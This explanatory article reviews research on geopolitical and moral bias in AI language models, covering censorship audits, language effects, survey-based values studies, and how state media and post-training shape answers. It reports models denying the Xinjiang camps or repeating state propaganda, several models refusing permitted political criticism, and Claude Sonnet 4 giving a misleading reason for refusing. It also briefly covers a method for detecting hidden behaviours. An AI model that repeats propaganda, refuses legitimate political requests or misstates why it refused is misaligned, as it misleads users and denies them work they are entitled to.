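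Users are less likely to notice a slanted answer than a refusal, so comparing answers from different models is more useful with the newer models, but users are probably less likely to do it.

The German company Aleph Alpha published a harsher assessment in September 2026, based on 967 hand-picked questions about topics sensitive in China. According to Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026), Aleph Alpha's grading system rated only 17 to 41 percent of the answers from six Chinese models as balanced, compared with 70 percent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and 92 percent for Mistral Small. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused to answer about two thirds of the questions.

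Aleph Alpha has a commercial interest in these results because it sells "sovereign" AI to governments and companies. Five days after the company published the benchmark, Pforzheimer-Zeitung's *Aleph Alpha* (2026) reported on its new language model, Kolibri, designed for public administration and industry. Jarvis AI notes that the company released its method and sample answers, so others can check the results. The gap itself is credible because Ozerov's results point in the same direction, but the percentages depend on what Aleph Alpha's grader counts as balanced.

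In a smaller audit, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested five Chinese models on ten false claims from media linked to the Chinese state. The models repeated the claims or failed to correct them 60 percent of the time, according to The Decoder's *China exports state propaganda with low-cost open source AI models*. Because the audit used only ten claims, each one counts for a tenth of a model's score.

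It is hard to say whether Chinese models are becoming more slanted. In a press release, *Political Bias Grows as the Adoption of Chinese AI Models Accelerates* (2026), LatticeFlow AI announced that bias had intensified, but the company was promoting its own test for bias. Comparing Pan and Xu's results with Ozerov's can't settle this either, because the researchers asked different questions and counted different things.

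The slant extends beyond Chinese affairs. When Aleph Alpha asked Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 about censorship in the United States, the model began with a fairly balanced account and ended by defending China's management of the internet. Estonia's foreign intelligence service found that DeepSeek left out key information about Estonia's security and inserted Chinese propaganda, according to CEPA, a think tank that works on European policy. An Estonian who knows that DeepSeek censors answers about the Tiananmen massacre might still trust its answers about Baltic security.

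### Asking in another language

People who answer surveys tend to agree with whatever statement they read, and so do language models. If a model agrees that an American commitment to defend Taiwan would do more to preserve stability than to undermine it, it may have a consistent position or it may just tend to agree. In *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2025) distinguished these possibilities by also giving each model the reverse statement, that the commitment would do more to undermine stability than to preserve it.

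Agreement was scored from −2 to +2, with the sign flipped for the reversed version of each statement. A model that agrees with both versions scores +1 and −1, which average to zero. A model that strongly agrees with the first (+2) and disagrees with the second (−1, flipped to +1) averages +1.5, a real lean towards the American position. The correction made a difference for Mistral Small, which agreed with statements more readily than any other model but also agreed with their opposites, so its net score was close to zero.

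Guey and colleagues tested five Chinese models, five American ones and Mistral Small on seven topics, in English and Mandarin. They repeated every combination 64 times, which gave 19,712 responses. On the final scale, −2 is the most pro-Chinese position and +2 the most pro-American. The Chinese models averaged −0.75, and all five leaned towards China. The American models averaged +0.12 and fell on both sides of zero.

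All eleven models moved towards China when the question was in Mandarin, by 0.84 points on average. In Portuguese the average shift was only 0.12 points, so the effect is mostly specific to Mandarin. Guey and colleagues also found that the effects of language and nationality simply add up. If we assume that Mandarin shifts both groups by the same 0.84 points, their averages imply roughly the following scores:

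| Models | Asked in English | Asked in Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| American | +0.54 | −0.30 |
| Chinese | −0.33 | −1.16 |

A Mandarin speaker who asks an American model therefore gets about the same slant as an English speaker who asks a Chinese one. Someone who reads both languages can find about as much difference by asking the same model in each language as by switching to a foreign model. People who read only one language still find a gap of almost 0.9 points between the two groups of models.

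That gap depends on the topic. It was 1.50 points on Taiwan and 1.18 on Xinjiang, but only 0.14 on the BRICS group of emerging economies and the dollar's dominance, where both sets of models leaned clearly towards China's position. A user who compared American and Chinese models on that topic would find little disagreement.

Each topic was tested with only one statement and its reverse, so a different statement about Taiwan might have given a different gap. The models also had to choose among four fixed answers. Ozerov found that when models were forced to answer yes or no, their results changed, sometimes substantially, and they reasoned more often about which answer the tester expected.

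Other audits mostly confirm that models' answers vary with the language used. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, whose author is a member of Taiwan's legislature, tested 17 models on Taiwan's sovereignty and found that 15 took measurably different positions in Chinese and English. In Ozerov's test, most models were more favourable to China in simplified Chinese than in English, Russian or Spanish, and the shift was much larger in models from China. Models were slightly less favourable to China in traditional Chinese, the script of Taiwan and Hong Kong, than in simplified Chinese.

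In *Controlling information in the age of AI*, Reporters Without Borders tested three Chinese chatbots on about 30 topics and, unlike Ozerov, got almost the same results in English, French and Japanese as in Mandarin. The two findings may be compatible, because Ozerov measured how far answers leaned, and an answer can become milder in English while still following the official line.

Ozerov also varied the hidden instructions that a company can give a model. Models generally leaned less towards China when the instructions stated that they were working inside a company in the United States, and some became more favourable to China when the stated location was mainland China. Two people can therefore get different answers from the same model in the same language because of an instruction that neither of them sees.

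### Models from Europe, Russia, the Gulf and Korea

*Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) covered more countries than the other audits and avoided direct political questions. The researchers asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures in whichever of the six official UN languages each model supported. Then, in a new conversation, they showed each model its own description and asked it to rate the writer's probable opinion of the person, from very negative to very positive.

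The first request resembles what ordinary users ask, and it does not reveal that anyone is testing the model's politics. But each model grades its own text, so two models could write equally warm descriptions and get different scores because one grades more harshly.

Buyl and colleagues then averaged the scores of people they had tagged with the same cause, such as equality or nationalisation. The Gulf models, Jais from the United Arab Emirates and Silma from Saudi Arabia, differed most from the rest, giving lower ratings to people associated with human rights, equality and minority groups. Both are small compared with most of the others, so part of the difference may reflect ability rather than outlook. Russian models were relatively favourable to people associated with traditional morality and anti-imperialism.

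Researchers compared American models asked in English with Chinese models asked in Chinese. The people the American models rated much higher were mainly Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists. Those the Chinese models rated much higher were mostly Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders.

The models' ratings differed most along a scale from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism, which accounted for 55 percent of the variation. The next largest difference, a scale with criticism of China at one end, accounted for 11 percent. Audits that cover only attitudes to China may therefore miss most of the variety among models.

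Models from the same country also differ. Google's Gemini rated people associated with progressive causes higher than xAI's Grok did, while Grok gave higher ratings to people associated with national sovereignty and centralised authority. Meta's models resembled Google's, and those of OpenAI and Anthropic resembled Grok. Among Chinese models, Qwen rated supporters of the United States and Europe more favourably than Baidu's model did. An American can therefore get different views on equality or national sovereignty from American models alone.

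These models date from 2024 or earlier, and none came from India, Africa or Latin America. Ozerov's newer panel adds a Korean, a Canadian and a German model. His chart appears to rank the models from most to least pro-China, and Chinese models take the first six places. Solar Pro 4, from South Korea, is seventh, ahead of four Chinese models. One of those four, MiMo V2.6 Pro, also ranks below three American models. Mistral Large 4 is fifteenth and Aleph Alpha's Kolibri is twentieth.

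National differences can also show up in routine work. In *We're Cooked!*, Gorovaia, Henestrosa and Yamshchikov (2026) asked eight models, in 17 languages, to translate recipes into the language of the "aggressor", "enemy", "coloniser" or "neighbour". The requests didn't name the target language, so the models had to guess which country the user meant. All eight chose Russian when the request was in Ukrainian, Georgian, Armenian or Azerbaijani, and Arabic when it was in Hebrew. The four Chinese models made similar choices, and GPT-5's choices were closer to theirs than to those of the other American models. Mistral Large differed most from the rest. Gorovaia and colleagues warn that a model may choose Russian because of its training data, which wouldn't imply any political position.

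### Topics on which American models hold back

Chinese models look more restricted in these audits partly because of which questions were asked. Pan and Xu started from lists of topics that the Chinese government censors, and Ozerov and Aleph Alpha also chose topics that are sensitive in China. American companies have little reason to avoid those topics. A fairer comparison would include topics that are awkward for each side. *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, by Lim and Röttger, does this by testing American and Chinese models on issues that concern both countries.

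There is some evidence that American models hold back too, such as the error messages that Noels and colleagues got from Gemini. In a test by Meta's Oversight Board, reported by Fortune (2026), models from four American companies, including Meta, refused requests to criticise a government more than twice as often if that government restricts political speech. A user refused by one of these models may not get much further by trying another American company's.

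American models can also use Beijing's vocabulary. Ozerov found that during routine tasks, some models, including OpenAI's most recent image model, insert official Chinese terms which imply that Taiwan is part of China.

### One question in several languages

Origin and language combine to affect how models answer the question of whether China has held people in internment camps in Xinjiang. In the French newsletter *Europe, we have a problem*, Mendès France (2026) put this and other sensitive questions to models that European companies and institutions offer, collecting 4,409 answers in the last week of October 2026. One was Amália, a model financed by the Portuguese state and derived from the European model EuroLLM. Its developers used DeepSeek to generate some of its safety data.

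| Model and language | Answers that denied |
|---|---|
| Mistral Medium, in Chinese | 69 of 70 |
| Mistral Medium, in French and English | 0 of 10 |
| American models | 2 of 138 |
| Amália, in Chinese | 11 of 12 |
| Amália, in Portuguese | 9 of 12 |
| Amália, in English | 6 of 12 |
| EuroLLM, in all three languages | 0 of 36 |

The first three rows cover only questions about the camps. The rows for Amália and EuroLLM also cover questions about the Uyghurs, Mao and the shootings of June 1989. The samples are small and uneven. A model that denied the camps in a quarter of its answers would still have about a 6 percent chance of giving ten answers without a denial. That uncertainty is trivial compared with the difference from 69 out of 70.

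Mendès France also tested Zhipu's GLM, which Mistral offers alongside its own models. Across all his questions, GLM refused to answer or repeated propaganda 64 percent of the time in Chinese and 47 percent in English.

Suppose someone asks GLM, Mistral Medium and an American model about the camps in Chinese. Mistral will almost certainly deny that they exist, GLM may well deny it or evade the question, and the American model will very probably confirm it. Someone who goes by the majority answer could easily conclude that the camps are only an American claim, especially since a French company's model seems to contradict it. If the same person asks in English, Mistral confirms that the camps exist, and the majority probably does too.

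A reader of all the answers would learn that the matter is in dispute. They would also see that Mistral's answers in two languages contradict each other, so at least one must be false, but they could discover this without consulting a second model. The answers that confirm the camps exist would also give them names, dates and sources. Journalists, researchers and the United Nations have documented the camps, so the reader can follow those leads instead of counting how many models agree.

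Comparing the models' answers helps less with the Taiwan statement that Guey and colleagues used. American models averaged +0.82 on the topic and Chinese models −0.68. The statement is partly a prediction about whether an American commitment would preserve stability, so a reader cannot settle it by checking sources.

A model's country of origin was a poor predictor of its answers about Xinjiang. Users who chose Mistral or Amália for an independent European view would have got Beijing's position in Chinese, and often in Portuguese too from Amália. EuroLLM, another European model, never gave a denial. Buying from a provider in another country may give users a different answer, but they have to test that model in the language they use.

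When a gap in one model's answers is known, a foreign model often fills it. The American models in Pan and Xu's study answered nearly all the questions that BaiChuan mostly refused. But an auditor cannot tell from the answers alone why a model has a gap. Mistral Medium's denials, for example, could come from Chinese web pages, the outputs of Chinese models or a choice by its developers. The cause matters because models that learned a falsehood from the same source will probably all repeat it.

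Auditors also know in advance which questions to ask. Pan and Xu point out that well-informed users may ask about a banned subject mainly to test the chatbot, and learn little from its refusal. People who have never heard of Liu Xiaobo have the most to gain from a second model, but they may not notice the error when an answer calls him a Japanese scientist.

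## Moral surveys and shared refusals: where models from different countries agree

Political audits concentrate on subjects that governments dispute, such as Taiwan. Researchers have also asked models ordinary moral questions, such as whether divorce or corporal punishment is ever justifiable. Chinese and American models give much more similar answers to these questions, and their answers are closer to those of Americans than of Chinese people.

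### Chinese models with American survey answers

In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave two questionnaires to ten Chinese and ten American models. The first, the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, has 36 statements about care, equality, fair reward, loyalty, authority and purity, and respondents rate how well each one describes them. The second was a set of 19 questions from the World Values Survey, an international poll. Respondents rate actions such as divorce, euthanasia and terrorism from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable).

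Each model answered both questionnaires 20 times in English and 20 times in Chinese. The researchers compared each model's average answers with the individual answers of 517 Chinese and 515 Americans on the moral foundations questionnaire, and of 2,808 Chinese and 2,357 Americans on the values survey.

They measured how alike two respondents were by cosine similarity, which treats each respondent's 19 answers as the coordinates of an arrow and takes the cosine of the angle between the two arrows. The result is 1 if the arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Because some people give high ratings to everything, the researchers first rescaled each respondent's answers to average zero. This makes cosine similarity the same as the ordinary correlation coefficient.

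All the models resembled the American respondents more than the Chinese ones. On the values survey, similarity to Americans was higher by 0.30 on average. This gap was only 0.03 smaller for Chinese models (about 0.285) than for American ones (about 0.315). On the moral foundations, the gap was about 0.175, and a model's origin made no detectable difference. The values survey figures leave out five models, two of them Chinese, that refused at least one question every time.

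On the moral foundations questions, much of the gap came from statements about care, which Americans and models rated highest and Chinese respondents rated only average. On the values survey, models and Americans found homosexuality and casual sex more justifiable than Chinese respondents did, and corporal punishment less justifiable. No single question accounted for more than about a tenth of the gap. Despite China's "Core Socialist Values" rule, Chinese models rated homosexuality as slightly more justifiable than American models did.

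The main comparison already paired Chinese respondents with the models' answers in Chinese, so questioning in English does not explain the gap. Haslett and colleagues also told models that they were Chinese or American. On the values survey, similarity rose by 0.042 when the language matched the respondents' nationality, by 0.038 when the assigned nationality did, and by only 0.008 when the model's country of origin did. On average, an American model questioned in Chinese would therefore come closer to Chinese respondents' views than a Chinese model questioned in English, but its answers would still be closer to those of Americans.

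### How American the shared outlook is

Haslett and colleagues compared only two nationalities, so a model that was not much like Americans could still come out as "American" if it was even less like Chinese people. Across all their conditions, the average similarity between a model and a person was 0.43 on the values survey and 0.21 on the moral foundations, so the models did not closely match either population.

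The moral foundations results have another problem. The average answers of the Chinese respondents were slightly closer to those of individual Americans than to those of individual Chinese. Part of the gap on that questionnaire may therefore arise because Chinese respondents differ more from one another, which would lower their similarity to any set of answers. But Haslett and colleagues found that each of the 20 models leaned towards the Americans much more than the Chinese average did. The values survey is better evidence, because the Chinese average on it did match Chinese individuals best.

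*Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 106 models with about 95,000 World Values Survey respondents from many countries. It scored models and people on the ten basic values in the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, such as tradition, security and self-direction. Most of the models were further from their closest country than the two most dissimilar countries were from each other, so "American" may be the wrong name for the outlook the models share. GPT-5, DeepSeek's chat model and Moonshot's Kimi K2 were all closest to the same group of people, about a tenth of respondents, who value novelty, power and independence.

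Zhang and colleagues describe the leading models as a tight cluster, but their figures include large exceptions. Doubao, from the Chinese company ByteDance, was 0.54 from the human average, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was 1.51 away. The two models are therefore at least 0.97 apart, nearly twice the average distance between two people.

A Western lean also appears in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad, 2026). The researchers asked twelve models ten survey questions and plotted the answers on a map that political scientists use to compare national cultures. One axis runs from survival, a concern with security, to self-expression, and the other from traditional to secular values. Ten models answered enough questions to be placed on the map, and all ten, including four Chinese ones, fell in the self-expression half.

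The models differed widely on the other axis, but not by country. Two small versions of Alibaba's Qwen were among the most secular, at about 3.8 and 4.0, while a larger version scored −0.6. OpenAI's GPT-4o, at 0.2, was much closer to the larger Qwen than the smaller Qwens were.

There is less evidence about models from other regions, but it points the same way. Shahid (*Computational Orientalism*, 2026) compared GPT-4 with Falcon3, a small model from Abu Dhabi, in 280 conversations, most of them about the Middle East. Both models routinely treated Western ways of analysing politics as neutral and universal. Falcon3 was rated more biased overall, at 2.18 against 1.73 on a scale from 0 to 3, though its smaller size may explain that. Another AI model did the rating, and Shahid did not measure how well its scores agreed with independent human judgments. Shahid also cites research by Agarwal and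 others, which found that none of six models built for Indian languages was closer to Indian values than Western models were. The average American survey respondent was closer to those values than any of the six.

### Whether survey answers predict anything

Nguyen and Ahmad intended their study mainly as a warning about such surveys. They reworded the instructions 30 ways, varying the tone and the description of the respondent, and repeated one version with different random settings. For each model and question, they added the variation from rewording to the variation from repetition and divided the sum by the spread between models. In 49 of 117 cases (42 percent), the result was greater than 1, so a single answer could not reliably distinguish the model from the others. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its rating of homosexuality in 25 of 29 rewordings. Changing only the tone moved one model 2.4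 units on the map, as far as some countries are from each other.

This is a strong objection to ranking models by nationality, but a weaker one to the claim that they share an outlook. The ratio divides the noise by the spread between models, so it also rises when models agree. Changing the tone also tended to push the models further towards self-expression rather than back towards the middle.

Requiring a numerical answer creates another problem when a model refuses to give one. Llama 3.1 refused to rate homosexuality or abortion, and AceGPT, a model for Arabic speakers, refused to answer about national pride. Human cultures differ especially sharply on these questions, so leaving out the refusals may make models look more alike or more different than they are.

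The more basic doubt is whether a model's ratings are related to the advice it gives. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) tested this on five American and five Chinese models, using 3,000 dilemmas posted on Reddit. In one, a separated mother objects to her son's father taking the boy to his new partner's house without consulting her. For each dilemma, they gave the models sets of four possible actions, each expressing a different one of Schwartz's ten values. They recorded how often a model chose each value and compared this with its answers to a standard values questionnaire.

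The questionnaire predicted models' choices poorly, with an average correlation of 0.32, and people's choices only slightly better, at 0.41. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites other studies in which models' stated preferences differed from their choices. We therefore cannot assume that a Chinese model with American-style survey answers will give American-style advice.

But the models' choices were even more alike than their survey answers. Every pair of models, whatever their countries, chose the ten values with frequencies that correlated at 0.99 or higher. Between pairs of the 47 American participants, the correlation ranged from −0.79 to 0.98. The models also had a correlation of 0.99 with the participants' average, so they reproduced the average priorities but not the differences between participants.

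The contrast with people is probably somewhat exaggerated. Each participant judged just over a hundred dilemmas, far fewer than the models did, so chance affected the participants' results more. A correlation between overall frequencies can also hide disagreement over particular cases, since two models may choose security equally often but in different dilemmas. GPT-4o and Qwen wrote all the possible actions, so the test could not reveal a response that neither would have thought of.

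Longer written answers show similar results, although the scores depend heavily on how they are graded. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for German public administration, tests whether models support values such as equality and freedom. A language model acting as judge gave high scores to models from every region. A separate program that the researchers trained for the task gave more varied scores, with medians of 0.87 for peace but 0.65 for freedom. No model consistently wrote against the values.

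### Evidence that origin matters

Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements*, reach the opposite conclusion to Haslett and colleagues. They asked two American models in English and two Chinese models in Chinese whether they agreed with 281 statements from Kialo, a debating website. They scored the replies on the social psychologist Geert Hofstede's six cultural dimensions, which include individualism and acceptance of unequal power. On all six, the two groups of models differed in the same direction as the American and Chinese populations. The American models favoured a ban on unpaid internships and a right to decide when and how to die, and the Chinese models opposed both.

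These are substantive moral disagreements, and a user who consulted both groups would learn something from them. But Negru and colleagues based the group comparison only on statements about which the groups had disagreed, so it shows the direction of the differences but exaggerates their size. The researchers also published each model's scores over all the relevant statements, on a scale from −2 to +2. On every dimension, the two American models, GPT-4.1 and Llama 3, are further apart than the averages for the two countries. The American models differ by 0.20 to 0.91 points, and the country averages differ by at most 0.23.

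The national averages still differ in the expected direction on five of the six dimensions, so there may be a real but small effect. With only two models per country, one unusual model can change the result. DeepSeek was unusual in that its scores on attitudes to unequal power resembled those of the American models, while Qwen's scores fitted Chinese culture well.

Models also differ on dilemmas that involve public institutions. Powdthavee (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?*, had six models rate the acceptability of actions such as evading tax or reporting an employer's misconduct. In Mandarin, DeepSeek was stricter than the four Western models it was compared with. A randomly chosen DeepSeek rating would be stricter than a randomly chosen Western one about 58 percent of the time, counting ties as half. There was no clear difference on personal dilemmas,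 such as deceiving a friend, and the difference over institutions nearly vanished in English.

Powdthavee also found signs that blunt wording hides variation. Models' ratings varied more between languages for dilemmas that only hinted at an institution's failure than for personal dilemmas. There was no significant increase when the dilemma stated the failure outright, though the direct comparison of the two wordings fell just short of statistical significance. If the pattern is real and also applies to differences between models, questionnaires like those of Haslett and colleagues, which name each action plainly, may understate how much models disagree.

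Older studies are also divided. Shahid cites work by Fenech-Borg and others in which GPT-4 and Baidu's ERNIE Bot each reflected the dominant norms of its home country. *Beyond Partisan Leaning* (2024) tested models from the United States, Europe, China and the Middle East on American politics and found no statistically significant link between region and ideology. The results are consistent if origin clearly affects models' answers on topics close to state power, as in the political audits, but has only a small effect on their answers about family, sex and personal conduct.

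### Refusing to criticise repressive governments

Models from different countries also share some refusals. For the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, researchers asked ten models from six companies to write protest flyers and satirical poems about the governments and leaders of ten countries and territories. Five of these, including China, Saudi Arabia and Thailand, enforce laws against criticising the authorities. The other five, including the United States, Japan and Taiwan, have no such laws or rarely enforce them. The researchers sent the requests in English in March 2026 from Australia, where such criticism is legal.

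On average, the models refused 34 percent of the requests about restrictive governments and 14 percent of those about permissive ones. These averages conceal large differences between models:

| Model | Company | Refusals, permissive governments | Refusals, restrictive governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | xAI | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Google | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 23% | 24% |
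| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 0% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 4% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | 7% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Anthropic | 16% | 59% |

DeepSeek's refusals were well within the American range. R1 behaved almost exactly like Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick. The gap between the two kinds of government was widest for Claude Sonnet 4, an American model. Someone whose request Claude refused would have done better with Grok than with DeepSeek, and a user of Gemini 3 Pro could have switched to another Google model. The variety that helps users here comes from differences between American models.

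DeepSeek did differ when the researchers asked for opinions. When either DeepSeek model answered whether there were good reasons to protest against the Chinese authorities, it always answered no. Only 2 percent of R1's opinions on Turkey's authorities were favourable, so it was not deferring to strong governments in general. Llama would still have been a poor check on DeepSeek's answers about protest, because it also answered that there were no good reasons to protest against Xi Jinping. Llama's answer seems to have had a different basis, since it never recommended supporting a restrictive government, and across all the models, 57 percent of the answers against protesting such governments mentioned risk.

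The stated reasons for refusing were often misleading. Claude Sonnet 4 refused every request for a flyer against Xi, sometimes on the grounds that it does not make such material about any political leader, but it wrote all five flyers requested against Donald Trump. A user could discover this inconsistency by changing the name in the request, without using a second model.

The Board cannot tell whether these refusals come from training data, safety training or deliberate policy. It tested copies of the models on Google's and Microsoft's cloud services with the optional filters switched off, so DeepSeek's own app may refuse more. Its results cover only ten countries and territories, and newer versions of the models may behave differently.

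### What a user misses when every model agrees

Suppose a parent in China asks DeepSeek, GPT and Gemini whether corporal punishment is ever justifiable. If the survey results carry over to advice, all three answers will probably be more disapproving than a typical Chinese respondent's. This agreement is weak evidence for the view if the models learned it from similar sources, but the parent may take it as strong confirmation because the models come from companies in two rival countries.

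The shared answer may be right even though it resembles American opinion, and many Chinese people would agree with it. But the parent doesn't learn that many others disagree, or why.

Chinese and Western models may under-represent some of the same groups. Liu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-cultural value alignment frameworks for responsible AI governance*, examined more than 20 Chinese and Western models and found that both groups of models under-represented younger people's values, so switching between them would not correct the problem.

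Users who suspect that the models lean the same way can state their country or ask any of the models for the best case against its own answer. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) found that stating the user's country made the advice of three models much less individualistic. This effect seems stronger than the one Haslett and colleagues got by giving a model a nationality, perhaps because advice leaves more room to adapt than a numerical rating. Both methods depend on users already suspecting that another view exists, and they have no reason to suspect this when all the models they compare agree.

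## Where national and shared leanings come from

Agreement between three chatbots is good evidence for an answer only if they reached it separately, which depends on where each one got it. Developers in every country can download the same web text, which tends to give their models similar leanings. Post-training seems to contribute most to the differences between models, because each company does its own and answers to its own government. Training on a rival's outputs probably makes models more similar, though nobody has established by how much.

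### State media in the pretraining text

Waight, Yang and colleagues provide the fullest evidence on pretraining in *State media control influences large language models* (Nature, 2026). They asked whether a government that controls its own press also influences AI models it has no power to regulate. Five of their six studies concern China.

They started with two collections of text that the Chinese state had coordinated: 530,694 newspaper articles that followed a government script, and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought. They then looked for the same wording in the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training dataset. They counted two documents as a match if the documents shared enough five-word sequences that human readers would generally suspect copying.

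About 3.1 million documents matched. They made up 1.64 percent of the Chinese part and outnumbered pages from Chinese-language Wikipedia by about 41 to 1. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share that matched ranged from 3 to 24 percent. Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a developer who excluded those sites would still take in most of the material.

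OpenAI and Anthropic do not disclose what they train on, so the second study tested whether their models had memorized phrases typical of the state-coordinated text. The researchers picked 1,000 such phrases, each twenty words long, gave each model the first ten words of each and checked whether it produced the rest. Five models from the two companies completed between 3 and almost 10 percent of the phrases, a rate at least as high as for phrases typical of other Chinese web text. The phrases from the state-coordinated text were probably in the models' training data.

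The third study tested whether such text changes a model's answers. Waight and colleagues started with Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model from Meta that had been trained on little Chinese text. They further pretrained some copies on scripted news, some on unscripted state-controlled news on the same topics and dates, and some on random Chinese web pages. They then gave all the copies ordinary post-training in English.

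After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave answers in Chinese that were more favourable to China's government than the original model's almost 80 percent of the time. The other two kinds of text had a weaker effect in the same direction. After 64,000 articles, the copy trained on scripted news answered that China is a democracy, while the copy trained on random web pages still called it an autocracy. The effect was strongest in Chinese, but it also appeared in Japanese, which shares many characters with Chinese, and to some extent in English.

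A few thousand articles may influence a model more when they come at the end of training than when they are scattered through trillions of words. Waight and colleagues acknowledge they cannot tell how closely their experiment resembles commercial training, so they looked for the same pattern in commercial models.

In the fourth study, researchers asked models the same political questions in Chinese and in English. Nine research assistants compared pairs of GPT-3.5's answers without knowing which language each question had been asked in. They chose the answer to the Chinese question as more favourable to China's government 75 percent of the time. On questions that were not about China, they chose it about half the time. A language model acting as judge found the same pattern in newer models, and the gap was wider in each company's larger model. The judge chose the answer to the Chinese question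 88 percent of the time for Claude Opus and 69 percent for Claude Sonnet, and 84 percent for GPT-4o and 73 percent for GPT-3.5. The fifth study found the same pattern in answers to questions that real people had asked about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party.

The language gap may also arise because people who write in Chinese think better of China than people who write in English, even without state-scripted text. The sixth study covers 37 other countries, each home to at least 70 percent of the speakers of its main language. If the gap came only from national pride, it should appear regardless of press freedom. But the GPT and Claude models gave more favourable answers in the national language than in English mainly where the press is less free. In the countries with the freest press, the answers were about as favourable as in English, or less so. This is still a correlation, and countries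 without a free press differ from the rest in many other ways.

The researchers point out that no single study settles the matter, but the six together make a good case that one state's media can tilt another country's models, especially in that state's language. The tilt is also shared across companies. If a Mandarin speaker switches from GPT to Claude, both models have probably learned from the same scripted news. This would help explain why all eleven models that Guey and colleagues tested moved towards China in Mandarin.

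State media's influence on AI models may grow without anyone planning it. State news outlets often publish for free, while many independent newspapers charge readers and some are suing AI companies to keep their articles out of training data. Waight and colleagues think the influence so far has been unintentional, but a government that learned of it would have a reason to publish more.

### How much text developers share

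CulturaX combines two earlier datasets, both drawn from Common Crawl, an archive of more than 250 billion web pages. Waight and colleagues describe Common Crawl and the datasets built from it as common sources for training language models. Anyone can download them, so Chinese, French and American companies can all start from the same pages.

Companies rarely publish their training data, so the amount of overlap is unknown. The memory test covered only OpenAI and Anthropic, both American companies. Two developers could download the same archive and end up with different data, because each decides how much Chinese text to include and which pages to filter out.

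The script a question is written in can determine which part of the web a model draws on. *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (Ko, 2026) examined 740,000 Chinese web documents and found that passages about Taiwan used Beijing's terms 3.7 times as often in simplified characters as in traditional ones. Ko, a Taiwanese legislator, then asked a compressed model from the American company Nvidia whether Taiwan is part of the People's Republic of China. The model gave "yes" a probability of 0.91 in simplified characters and 0.06 in traditional ones, although both versions had the same words in the same order. Similar statements about Japan, New Zealand and South Korea produced almost no gap between the scripts.

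Pretraining on the web would explain this result, but Nvidia's documentation also lists post-training data that it generated with Chinese companies' models. Ko could not establish whether that data contributed.

### What post-training adds

Bladon and Bent (2026) argue in *It's the Humans, Not the Data* that geopolitical bias comes from post-training. They studied seven open-weight models, three from Western companies and four from Chinese ones. For each, they compared the base model, which has only been through pretraining, with the chat model the company made from it.

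Each model read short accounts of a conflict between two countries. In one, a military aircraft enters another country's airspace and is shot down, and the two governments disagree about whether the intrusion was deliberate. The model had to choose which country acted more justifiably and, separately, which acted less justifiably. Bladon and Bent swapped the countries' roles and the order of their names, and kept the 31 scenarios in which models usually switched their choice when the question was reversed. These steps removed the effect of models' tendency to prefer whichever answer comes first.

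They measured preference in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds that a model favours a country. Zero means no preference, +1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 in China's favour and +3 means about 20 to 1. Six of the seven base models scored between −0.73 and −0.15 in English, close to neutral and to one another. The chat versions of those six ranged from −2.77 to +2.91. Post-training therefore widened the range almost tenfold, or about fivefold if the most pro-China model is excluded.

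All three Western models moved away from China. Three of the four Chinese models moved towards it:

| Model | Company | Base model | Chat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | Alibaba | −0.15 | +2.91 |
| Baichuan 2 | Baichuan | −0.25 | +0.17 |
| GLM 4 | Zhipu | −1.47 | −0.10 |
| Yi 1.5 | 01.AI | −0.47 | −0.72 |

Six of the seven models moved toward their maker's country or region. If each direction were a coin toss, a split at least this lopsided would occur one time in eight. Only Qwen ended up clearly favouring China, and GLM's base model behaved oddly enough to suggest that it may already have had some post-training. The evidence that post-training moves models apart is much stronger than the evidence that nationality determines where they end up.

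Qwen's preference for China was unusually broad, appearing about as strongly in disputes over airspace and trade as in more political ones. When Bladon and Bent replaced the real countries with invented ones, Qwen favoured Chinese-sounding Zhaodong most and English-sounding Bretherland least. Telling Qwen to answer as neutrally as possible removed less than half of its preference for China.

This evidence has two gaps. A base model may score near zero because it has no preference or because multiple-choice questions fail to reveal one, and Mistral's base model hardly ever produced a valid choice. The scenarios also leave out Taiwan, Tiananmen and Xinjiang, the subjects on which political audits found the largest differences.

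*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) partly fills the second gap. Using only harmless text, researchers trained the base version of Qwen 2.5 to reproduce the chat version's activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. The two versions then matched on other subjects too, but still differed sharply on sensitive questions about China. The same procedure with Llama 2 left no such difference. Alibaba's post-training therefore seems to have changed how Qwen handles these questions in particular.

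Bladon and Bent's figures suggest that both pretraining and post-training matter, although their title seems to contradict Waight and colleagues. All seven base models moved towards China, by 0.06 to 0.81, when the questions were in Chinese. Base models have had no post-training, so this shift presumably came from the text they were trained on. The translations may also have caused some of it, because Claude wrote them in the style of Xinhua, China's state news agency. The shift is small compared with the 3.06 that post-training added to Qwen.

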